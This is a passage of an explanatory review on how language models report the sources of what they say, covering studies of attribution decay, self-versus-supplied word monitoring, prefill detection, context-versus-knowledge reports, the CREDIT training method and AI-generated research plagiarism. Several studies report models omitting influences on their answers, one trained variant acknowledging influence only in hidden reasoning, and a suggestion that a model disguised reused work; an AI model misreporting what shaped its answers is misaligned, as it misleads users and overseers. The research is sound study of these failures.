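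This works if each source has its own combination of components. With four components and two assigned to each source, there are six possible pairs, enough for six sources. Switching off one source's pair still leaves every other source with at least one of its components. With 20 components and ten for each source, there are 184,756 combinations, more than enough for the largest dataset in the study.

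Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these models on between 256 and 162,770 images. The more images a model had trained on, the smaller the average radius. This was true whether they counted a source as a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. It was also true of models that generated pictures from written prompts.

A model trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match in the training data was a 15th-century painting, possibly by Robert Campin. Removing all of Campin's works changed the picture considerably. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left that picture largely unchanged, so its resemblance to his landscape would have been a poor guide to what had caused it.

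Dai and Gifford tested whether a single image makes less difference in a large dataset simply because it is a smaller share of the data. They divided images of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so the share they removed stayed the same as they increased the total from 256 images to 8,192. The radius still shrank. They also trained 1,280 small models from scratch, each without one image, to check that the method of switching off components had not produced the result.

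The effect of removing a source usually became small but did not disappear. But when Dai and Gifford used pure black-and-white digits, which can match exactly, 14 of the 3,731 generated digits would have been identical whichever source they removed.

They suggest that attribution decay happens because large datasets repeat the same useful features in many places. Since the repetition is in the data, they expect other kinds of model to show the decay too. This is plausible for language models, but their experiments did not test it. However large a language model's training data is, it also contains facts that only one document states, and removing that document could still change the answer. Even among image models, very large ones reproduce a training image almost exactly at a rate of about one in a million.

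Better influence estimates would not reveal a hidden source for a common fact. *MAGIC* (2025) introduced a method that predicts how deleting training data would have changed a particular model, much more accurately than earlier methods. But for the grapefruit warning, even a perfect estimate of the effect of deleting one page would be close to zero. A correct source report would have to be something like "this is widely published".

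People know many things in the same way. Suppose a neighbour knows that oranges contain vitamin C. She has heard it from her parents, at school, in advertisements and from friends with colds, and she would still know it without any one of these. She cannot say where she learned it, and "everyone knows that" would be a fair answer. This differs from ordinary source amnesia because no single forgotten occasion would fully explain how she knows it.

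She might still remember a particular lesson about sailors with scurvy. The memory could be accurate in every detail without being the reason she knows about oranges today.

Defining a source by the effect of removing it ignores how a fact was first learned, because it compares only the final results. If the neighbour first heard about vitamin C from her mother, it seems natural to say that she learned it from her mother, even though she would otherwise have learned it at school a year later. Similarly, a model may have learned a fact mostly from an early page, before it was trained on the others. Whether that page is "the source" depends on whether the person asking wants to know how the model acquired the fact or what its answer now depends on.

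A test of source memory is easier to score if each fact has only one source, as with the facts invented by Schacter and colleagues and by Khalifa and colleagues. Failing to name the source of such a fact is clearly an error, but failing to name one document for the grapefruit warning is not, because the warning has more than one source.

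## What models report about sources within a conversation

Researchers can rarely tell which training documents a model learned a fact from, and a common fact may not depend on any single document. Sources within a conversation are easier to study because the experimenter writes everything the model receives, and can remove one source, rerun the model without retraining it, and see whether the answer changes.

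A conversation also has few possible sources. Suppose the man pastes in a leaflet about simvastatin, mentions something his doctor told him, and discusses both with a model. Anything the model claims could come from the leaflet, the man, its own earlier messages or its weights. A source report is the model's statement about which of these a claim came from.

The text normally stays in the context window throughout, so a model that gets the source wrong usually still has access to the evidence. These experiments therefore test something different from the neighbour's memory, and from a model's ability to cite its training documents.

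### The user's words or the model's own

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open-weight models on a task that psychologists use to study whether people can tell what they perceived from what they imagined. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters. The others were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and a larger Llama 4. On each trial, the model received a word and either a second word to copy or a blank to fill with a word of its own. It later had to label the second word "external" (supplied in the prompt) or "internal" (its own) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

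In the first experiment, the source question came either in the same turn as the word pair or two turns later. Every model correctly identified all the words it had generated itself. This alone proves little, because a model that always answered "internal" would do the same. Accuracy on the supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% right when it did everything in one turn and 100% when the steps came in separate turns. The smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, got only 47.9% right with separate turns.

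Many of the errors on supplied words began with a failure to copy. When Gemma 3 12B did everything in one turn, it wrote a different word from the supplied one 63.2% of the time. If it then answered "internal", the researchers marked it wrong, even though it had made up the word it wrote. Whenever it copied the word correctly, it also named the right source. With separate turns, it miscopied only 10.4% of the words, but it named the right source for just 53.5% of those it copied correctly, and the remaining errors on those words were about the source.

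The second experiment put the source questions at the end. A model first completed 10 or 20 word pairs, half of them with words of its own. Each test question then showed only the first word of a pair and asked where the second had come from. In half the runs, the model received feedback after every answer. The researchers ran each combination of model, list length and feedback 200 times.

| Delayed test | Right about supplied words | Right about its own words |
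|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| All runs | 66.4% | 47.6% |

The models had been perfect on their own words in the immediate test, but now they did better on the supplied words than on their own. Most of this reversal seems to come from a tendency to answer "external". Without feedback, the models gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own. One version of Gemma 3 27B labeled all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs and all of them internal in the other 24.

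Signal detection theory provides a measure that separates such habits from the ability to tell the sources apart. Let $H$ be the share of its own words that a model calls internal, and $F$ the share of supplied words that it wrongly calls internal. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of word apart has a $d'$ of 0, whichever answer it prefers. Without feedback, most of the six models were close to 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with an average of 2.0 on the shorter list. With only five words of each kind, and the researchers' correction for small samples, a perfect score would have been about 2.8.

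Ranjan and colleagues describe the test as delayed, but the earlier turns, with their supplied words and blanks, were part of the same conversation. A person holding the transcript could have looked up every answer, so the models' failure was more like neglecting to check notes at hand than like forgetting them. However, the researchers left the length of the context window at the software's default. If any conversation exceeded it, the software may have dropped the earliest turns, making those words unavailable to the models.

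### Feedback and confidence

The feedback told the model whether its last answer was right and which source was correct. On average across the six models, it removed the preference for "external" but did not make the models better at telling the sources apart. With feedback, they answered "external" for 57% of the supplied words and 43% of their own, a gap of 13 percentage points, compared with 15 points without feedback.

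The average combines opposite effects. On the shorter list, feedback raised Llama 3.3's $d'$ from 2.0 to 2.3 but lowered Gemma 3 12B's to −0.95, so Gemma was more likely to claim the supplied words than the ones it had generated. Gemma must have had some information about the sources, because guessing would produce a score around 0. The researchers do not know why feedback reversed Gemma's answers.

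Feedback also made copying worse, multiplying the odds of a miscopied word by about 3.7. The extra text, more than the correction itself, may have distracted the models from a simple instruction. Each feedback message added several lines to the prompt, and messages about wrong answers also included a warning that the error might be one of formatting.

Confidence barely predicted accuracy in the delayed test. Within a run, models were on average only 0.001 points more confident when right than when wrong, on a scale from 1 to 6. They were 0.06 points more confident when right without feedback and 0.06 points less confident when right with it, so these small differences nearly cancelled out in the average. Confidence varied far more between models than between right and wrong answers. In the immediate test, however, models were more confident when they were right.

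With feedback and the shorter list, Llama 3.3 tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 34% of the time, counting ties as half. This seems to be because the model was more confident about one kind of word than the other. Among the supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence a better guide to whether it was right.

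People who do this task with similar word pairs also tend to say they saw words they only imagined. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the source monitoring framework explains both cases, because supplied words come with more details about how they arrived. However, a preference for one answer would produce the same result in the models, and this explanation better fits the near-zero $d'$ of most of them. The comparison with people is also only qualitative, because the human studies used different designs.

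The models differ more clearly from people when two words are closely related. People more easily think of the second word and then more easily mistake it for one they saw. In the models, relatedness had a negligible effect on source accuracy, and in the first experiment it made copying slightly more reliable. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's leading models may do much better.

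### Disowning words that someone else inserted

A developer can write part of a model's reply, a technique called prefilling. The model then continues from words it did not choose, though they appear in the transcript as its own. This is an unusual source problem because the obvious clue to who wrote the words, the turn they appear in, is misleading.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first version 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude models judge whether they meant to say something. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter used prefilling to replace its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the model usually said it was an accident.

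The model could have reached that verdict by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by using activations from before the reply, which might already contain the word the model was about to say. To test which it used, Lindsey changed the activations but not the text. He recorded the activations when a model was about to answer "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting pattern to the activations for the sentence.

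When Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to Claude Opus 4.1's activations before the inserted word, the model was less likely to call the word an accident. It often claimed that the word was intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the right pattern only after the inserted reply, did not have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what its activations contained before the word appeared.

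Those activations could have made the sentence seem to be about bread, rather than acting as an intention to say "bread". The word would then have looked like a natural reply when the model judged it afterwards. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the change is unlikely to have simply overwritten the text. But the model might copy a sentence correctly and still misjudge what it was about. The invented reasons resemble CJ's explanation that he knew NCP from a car park, because both give a plausible origin for something that reached the speaker in another way.

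Newer models can sometimes recognise inserted text without any such interference. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preference, for example for blockbuster games over independent ones. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether its earlier words were its own, it disowned between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the insertion method. It never disowned text it had written. With more suggestive questioning, it detected up to 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

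A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models denied writing the text, while a mismatch in opinion mainly affected whether they returned to their usual preference. A model could therefore drop an inserted opinion and still claim to have written it. In longer programming tasks, some models were also more likely to claim a successful attempt as their own than a failed one. Style and success are both reasonable clues to authorship, but a model can use them without remembering that it wrote the text. The people who used a sentence's style to judge whether a chatbot had supplied their ideas relied on the same kind of clue.

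Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models recognize their own text, without asking the models. When a model with further training as an assistant continues its own text, the entropy of its next-token predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, is three to four times lower than when it continues text from elsewhere. This seems to be partly because its own text contains fewer tokens to which it would have assigned a low probability.

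The researchers found that models could also identify when someone had prefilled their reply, but that they relied on a different mechanism to do so, which became active only just before the verdict. So a model may process its own words differently throughout and still have to determine who wrote them when asked.

### The document or the weights

Suppose a model gives the right answer after reading a document that contains it. Asked whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge, it could work this out only when the question arrives, or it could use something left over from answering. Afendulev and colleagues, in *Context or Knowledge*, set out three possible explanations of its source report:

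- The model rereads the document and checks whether it contains the answer.
- The model compares the answer with what it knows, so that "Paris" as the capital of France seems to come from its knowledge, and "Tokyo" from the document.
- The model uses a trace that its earlier processing left behind.

They tested these on simple facts such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols. The model read a one-sentence document and answered a question. The instructions were to follow a relevant document even if the model disagreed with it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. The model then had to name the source of its answer in one word, "context" or "knowledge". The expected responses to the question about the capital of France were as follows.

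| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The experiments rely on the model's key-value cache. As the model processes text, each layer stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to determine how much to take from each stored value. Because the keys and values are stored, the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

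The values the model caches for a token depend on everything that came before it, so the cached values for "What is the capital of France?" are different after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow. The researchers could edit the cache to change the results of the model's earlier processing without changing the text of the question or answer.

The model first read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". Before asking about the source, the researchers either deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with the part from an irrelevant document. If the model reread the document to produce its report, it should now have answered "knowledge", but none of the four models tested, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, ever did. Similarly, when a model had answered "Paris" from its weights, inserting a document that said so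 did not change its report to "context". The models could quote the new documents, so they were able to read them.

Next, the researchers took two runs in which the model had given the same answer. In one, it had read that the capital of France is Paris and would report "context". In the other, it had read about snow and would report "knowledge". They copied the cache for the question and answer, but not for the document, from one run into the other. Every report changed to match the run the cache came from, in both directions and in all four models. Copying the cache from another run with the same kind of document changed nothing.

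This rules out the second explanation as a full account. The answer was "Paris" before and after the swap, so comparing it with the model's knowledge would have given the same result both times. Something in the cache for the question and answer must have determined the report. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of the reports followed the copied cache, and deleting or replacing the document still had almost no effect.

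The same question and answer could therefore lead to a different source report in a new conversation. If the man copied only his question and the model's answer into another chat, the model would process them without the leaflet, and the new cache would not contain the original trace.

### What the trace might record

The trace might mean that the document supplied the answer, or only that the document contained it. Afendulev and colleagues leave this open, but some of their results favour the weaker reading, at least for part of the trace. In three of the four models, copying only the question's cache changed 75% to 100% of the reports when the answers were identical. Copying only the answer's cache changed at most 3%. Much of the trace was therefore in place before the model wrote its answer.

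The researchers had also checked beforehand that each model knew the true facts. A model given a document saying "The capital of France is Paris" would have answered "Paris" without it. It is reasonable for the model to report "context" as its source, because the document was relevant and the instructions said to use it, but this does not mean the document changed the answer.

Other experiments link the trace more closely to whether the model uses the document. In the two smaller models, the researchers averaged the difference between the stored values after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting this difference after the models had answered reversed 98.9% to 100% of their reports at a suitable strength, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. The researchers then made the same change while the models were answering, using documents that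 contradicted the models' knowledge. One model switched from the document's answer to its own in 71% of cases, and the other did so in 51%. They switched from their own answer to the document's in 85% and 73% of cases, respectively. In every case, the instructions had told the model to give the answer it switched away from.

Pushing a model's activations far enough in some direction can change its behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction. Shih and colleagues raise this problem for research on how models choose between a document and their weights. In their own experiments, they swapped values that had occurred naturally when a claim carried high or low authority, which reproduced 30% to 68% of the effect of authority on which source the models followed. A direction learned from one task also worked poorly on another, closing 9% of the gap instead of 57%.

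The cache swaps partly address this objection because they also used values from real runs. Copying only the component along the researchers' chosen direction, without strengthening it, changed 97.9% of the reports in one model and all of them in the other. The evidence for a link to how a model chooses its answer is weaker because it comes from adding a fixed amount to the stored values.

These experiments don't measure how accurate source reports are in general. The researchers kept only runs in which the answer and the report were as expected, so that any change must have come from their edits. In most conditions at least 92% of runs qualified, which suggests that the models were good at this task. But the task was simple, with short documents and a choice of two words. A real conversation about simvastatin could contain several documents that disagree, and a claim that combines them.

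### Would the answer have been different?

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard, counting information as influential only if it changed the answer. They gave a model a question along with information such as a user's suggested answer, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer at first but in no more than one of the repeats, they counted the suggestion as influential. They counted it as not influential if the model rejected it or gave the same answer in at least three repeats. They excluded cases in between.

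Every prompt included an instruction to end the answer with a line naming any information it depended on, or "none" if the model had used only its own knowledge. One of the two kinds of error the model could make was a false attribution. Suppose a user asks which juice to avoid with simvastatin and says he thinks it is grapefruit. The model answers grapefruit, as it would have done anyway, but reports that it relied on his suggestion. He then thinks the model merely repeated his guess, when it had supported it independently.

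Suppose instead that he suggests orange juice. The model answers "orange juice", which it would hardly ever do without the suggestion, and reports that it didn't rely on anything he said. This omission could do more harm, because he may take the answer as independent confirmation of his mistake.

To count both errors equally, Zhou and colleagues used balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{named} \mid \text{influential}) + P(\text{not named} \mid \text{not influential})\right].$$

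A model that always names the suggestion, never names it or decides at random scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions, about half of them trivia and half about common misconceptions. The table gives the scores for six of these models, followed by those for two smaller open models before and after the training described below.

| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named suggestions that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
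|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 56% | 19% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 74% | 12% | 0.81 |

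Most of the frontier models rarely named a suggestion, whether or not it had changed their answer, but GPT-5 mini usually named it in both cases. Despite these low scores, wrong suggestions changed the frontier models' answers in at most about 12% of cases on the misconceptions and 6% on the trivia. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 cases where a suggestion had influenced its answer, compared with 897 for Qwen3-8B before training. Because the models faced different sets of cases, small differences between their scores are hard to interpret.

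A model can evidently be good at reporting one kind of source and poor at reporting another in the same conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced it. When similar information appeared as an answer key in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), it named the key in 92% of the cases where the key influenced it and in none of the cases where it didn't. GPT-5 never named the answer key, but the key influenced it only eight times.

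These results differ from those of Afendulev and colleagues, whose models nearly always gave the expected report, probably because the two studies defined the expected report differently. If a model knows the capital of France and reads a document naming Paris, it should report "context" in Afendulev and colleagues' study but should not name the document in Zhou and colleagues' study. Zhou and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, which both teams used, fit this explanation. Before extra training, the model named a web search result in 94% of the cases where the result had changed its answer and in 49% of those where it had not. This is roughly what one would expect if its reports depended partly on whether the information was available. User suggestions did not follow this pattern, since the model almost never named them.

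### Training models to report influence

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models with a method they call CREDIT. They had each model answer questions with some outside information and again without it, to find out whether the information had mattered. They corrected only the final line of each response, so that it named the source if the source had influenced the answer and read "none" otherwise. They then trained the model on its own corrected responses. The labels came from the model's own answers, so no person had to label anything.

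On a test of 105 trivia questions with user suggestions, the four models scored between 0.49 and 0.80 before training and between 0.85 and 0.90 afterwards. The larger set of questions allows a fairer comparison with the frontier models. On that set, the three main models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, still well above the frontier models' best score of 0.66.

When Qwen3-8B was simply told to name information only if its answer would have changed without it, its score rose from 0.49 to 0.51. Training it on the same final lines in a shuffled order left it at 0.50, so the benefit did not come from learning to write the line. Another version learned to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. It scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the final answer, so someone who read only the answer could not have told what had influenced it.

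A model can score high without having access to what caused its answer. A simple rule, naming the suggestion as the cause whenever it matches the answer, would score between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion has influenced them. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where this rule is no better than chance. The three main models scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on those answers in the smaller test.

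The trained models had learned to do more than check for agreement, but they may still have been inferring whether they had needed help. A model that can tell obscure questions from easy ones could guess that it needed help with the obscure ones. Asking an untrained model whether it knew the answer worked less well than CREDIT, so such guessing cannot be the whole explanation if the untrained model's reply is a fair measure of what it knows. The researchers do not claim that their models introspect.

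What the models learned also depended on the kinds of information they saw in training. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting search results, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either a suggestion or nothing. Training on suggestions, passages, search results and another AI's answers together raised Qwen3-8B's score on all four. It also helped with some kinds of information absent from training, such as a user's claim to be a professor in the field, but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt.

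The three main models scored lower, between 0.75 and 0.79, when a prompt contained two pieces of information that pointed to different answers. When another AI's answer had influenced them, the two Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time.

Even after training, about one in six of Qwen3-8B's reports on the smaller tests contained an error. The researchers examined 50 false attributions and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model credited information that agreed with an answer it would have given anyway. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer from the prompt as its own knowledge.

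## Whether models that reuse ideas commit cryptomnesia

Suppose the man asks a language model for a new way to stop people from taking simvastatin with grapefruit juice. The model suggests printing a warning on juice cartons and adds that nobody seems to have proposed this before, but a pharmacist proposed it years ago in a trade magazine. A person who made the same suggestion would commit cryptomnesia if she had read the magazine, reproduced the idea from memory and believed it was new.

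### Exposure, reproduction and belief

To show that the model was trained on text containing the idea, someone has to find the magazine in its training data. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the data. Otherwise, they can check whether the magazine came out before the training data's cutoff date, which shows only that the data could have included it.

Even a model that trained on the magazine may have formed the idea by combining what it learned elsewhere about juice, drugs and labels. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model without the magazine, or estimate the effect of doing so.

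A model's statement that an idea is new is, on its own, weak evidence that the model believes it is new. Research papers and advertisements often describe things as new, so a model can learn to write the word without assessing whether the idea is new.

If the model makes a memory error here, it resembles the one in Brown and Murphy's generate-new task, where people fail to recognise that an idea is old. It is harder to find a counterpart in models for the error of recalling someone else's idea as one's own, because a model usually has no record of the ideas it produced in earlier conversations. The error could still happen within one conversation, for example if the man suggests the carton warning and the model later calls the idea its own.

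### Copying in GPT-2

An open reconstruction of the training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contains over 8 million web documents, so researchers could check whether the model had been exposed to a passage. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-2's output with these documents. For each generated text, a search engine found the ten most similar documents, and software then looked for matching passages. The software distinguished exact copies of at least 256 characters, paraphrases, and "idea" copies, which condense or expand a passage's main content.

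The researchers also fine-tuned small versions of GPT-2 on specialised texts and looked for copying from those texts. The table gives the share of generated texts that contained each kind of copying, with ranges across three methods of choosing the next token.

| Model and the texts it might have copied | Exact | Paraphrase | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original training data | 0.47–0.70% | 0.16–0.32% | 0.05–0.38% |
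| Further trained on COVID-19 papers, those papers | 0.43–0.72% | 0.90–5.48% | 0.42–4.85% |
| Further trained on patent claims, those claims | 0% | 0.02–0.32% | 0–0.17% |
| Further trained on scientific abstracts, those abstracts | 0% | 0–0.03% | 0% |

Larger versions of GPT-2 generally copied more. Lee and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the software missed many cases, finding only 30% of the idea copies in a labelled test set. Only 62% of the idea copies it flagged in a sample were real. If both figures hold for the main results, the true rate of idea copying was about twice the reported one.

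The exact copies are good evidence of reproduction, since a model is very unlikely to produce 256 matching characters by chance. Some of the copied text was trivial, such as a newsletter sign-up notice that appeared 9,978 times in the collection. The paraphrases are harder to interpret. In one example, the model wrote that heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure raised the risk of severe COVID-19. The passage it supposedly plagiarised said much the same and cited other papers for it. Many papers reported this finding, so the model may have learned it elsewhere.

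The COVID-19 papers were more than twice as similar to one another as the texts in the other two specialised collections. When the researchers removed 11,120 papers that closely resembled others, the share of the model's texts containing paraphrasing fell from 6.0% to 4.1% with one method of choosing tokens. This could mean that repetition helps a model memorise, or that a text about COVID-19 is more likely to match some paper by chance when the papers say similar things. The researchers trained the model on 200,000 of the 500,000 papers, so they could have estimated the chance rate by counting how often its texts matched papers it wasn't trained on.

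In this experiment, GPT-2 received only a marker that separates documents and generated text from there. It did not describe that text as new. The results are therefore evidence that the model had seen and reproduced existing text, but not that it believed the text was original.

### Research proposals under suspicion

Systems that generate research proposals do have to produce something new. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts rated proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than those by people. Gupta and Pruthi suspected that reviewers who score novelty don't search hard for earlier versions of an idea, so in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) they told 13 experts in language processing to presume plagiarism and look for the source.

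The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, on topics the experts had named as their specialities. The rest were showcase examples that developers had already published, four of them proposals from the same system and ten of them papers from another system, The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers who wrote the earlier work whether they agreed.

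The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% including cases in which they could not be reached. Five of the 12 were among the 14 published examples. One of these five proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a 2023 paper under another name.

Experts who expect plagiarism may find too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the score by at least two points. The confirmed rate accounts for this. However, the experts didn't review any proposals written by people, so the study can't show that the model copied more than a researcher would. The model's ideas also seem to have been less varied than people's, judging by the titles of its proposals. Predictable ideas are more likely to match existing work even without copying.

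The study also doesn't establish whether the model got the earlier ideas from its training data or its context window. The experts considered only papers from before Claude's training cutoff, so Claude may have trained on them. But Si and colleagues' system first searches for relevant papers and gives them to the model as material for its initial ideas. If a copied paper was among them, the model took the idea from its context window, which is more like copying from notes than like cryptomnesia.

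Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the rewording in the "resonance graph" proposal could mean that the model had learned to disguise existing work. Rewording alone is poor evidence for this, because models rephrase most of what they write. To show that the model was disguising the work, researchers would need evidence that it had identified the source, such as a mention in its written reasoning.

A separate test more directly addresses whether models recognise old ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers as disguised proposals, then measured how often two models detected the copying.

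| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually detected the similarity when given both texts, but rarely from memory. GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the copies. Similarly, a person who fails to recognise an old idea in the generate-new task might recognise it at once on seeing the original list. But comparing two texts requires no memory of either, so the high scores with both texts don't show that the models had retained the papers. All 480 proposals were copies, so the test also can't show how often a model would wrongly call an original proposal a copy. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

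### Is missing attribution built in?

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that uncredited reuse follows from how models generate text. Models reproduce passages from their training data, and Mossel expects them to reproduce ideas and proofs too, usually in other words. They generate tokens without tracking which documents those tokens came from. A user who receives a fluent answer without a source may assume it is new and publish it. Mossel calls the result "automated plagiarism", meaning misattribution that the generation process causes even if no researcher intends it.

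The argument has limits that Mossel partly acknowledges. Models sometimes credit their sources correctly, and common knowledge needs no credit. The experiments by Khalifa and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues also showed that extra training can teach a model to name the document behind a fact. Missing attribution therefore results more from ordinary training than from generation itself. However, those experiments dealt with separate facts, and an idea that combines several papers would be harder to credit.

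Finding a near-duplicate in the training data would show only that the model had been exposed to the idea, although Mossel also treats it as the test that separates plagiarism from reasoning. The model might still have worked the idea out, as a student can solve a problem without remembering that she once saw the answer. Specialists can sometimes establish novelty without searching the data. If a model proves a famous conjecture, they would probably have known about an earlier proof, but they are much less likely to know every earlier version of a modest research proposal.

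Mossel asks developers who credit a discovery to AI to publish the training code, training data, model and full record of prompts and replies behind it, to help others tell reasoning from reuse. Mossel also suggests comparing how well models answer questions about older and more recent knowledge. If a model often produced ideas published before its training cutoff but rarely produced equally difficult ones published afterwards, much of its apparent originality would probably be reuse. This comparison would estimate how common reuse is without identifying the source of any one idea.

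### The disputed enzyme

A dispute over a biological discovery in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge a single case. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits its Claude models with the find, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data. They gathered over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from RNA, and wrote reports on 20 promising systems. One system, from viruses that infect bacteria, has a known enzyme beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, but nobody yet knows what it does.

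Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts. Drawing on *New York Times* reporting, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre worried Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

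Mestre later told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

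The similarity between the findings is weak evidence of copying because both describe the same DNA. A songwriter has many melodies to choose from, whereas any biologist who looks closely enough at these viruses will find the same repeats in the same place. The findings would match whether Claude learned about the system in training, people steered it there, or it noticed the repeats itself.

If Anthropic's statement is correct, Claude did not learn about the system from the Copenhagen team's conversations. It could still have learned something relevant from other texts, since earlier studies had described the enzyme. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told *The New York Times*, "Many of us know about these systems." Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication that describes ART as a whole.

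People gave the agents some direction. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues state in their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that they chose reverse transcriptases as the test case. This pointed the agents at the family of enzymes that the Copenhagen team was studying, but left them with over 200,000 enzymes to sort through. Bot Mutiny reports that the search ran without human intervention and that the researchers directed the analysis that followed.

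The strongest evidence for independent discovery is the record of the agents' work. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude found the system by reading the DNA sequences and noticing the unusual repeats. They also link its noticing the repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. So Claude had a way to find the repeats without already knowing about them. But the record might not show whether something from training had made this enzyme seem worth a closer look.

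Arbitrary details shared with the Copenhagen team's work would be better evidence of reuse than the finding itself. The team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". If an agent had used that name, or repeated a mistake from Mestre's drafts, coincidence would be hard to believe. The published accounts mention no such match, and outsiders can't look for one while the Copenhagen work remains unpublished. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the team first shared its work. If that model found ART, the discovery could be explained without exposure to the team's work. A failure would be inconclusive, because the model might just be weaker.

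Mestre's team may well have found the repeats first, but Claude's report of the same system can be cryptomnesia only if their work somehow reached Claude.

### Does the model have to believe that its idea is new?

On one view, a model commits cryptomnesia if it reproduces an idea it was previously exposed to and labels it new. Psychologists can't observe belief directly either, and Brown and Murphy counted any repeated item in the generate-new task as plagiarism. By the same standard, a model that offers an old idea when asked for a new one has made the same error. "Cryptomnesia" would then describe the model's behavior without implying that it experiences the idea as original.

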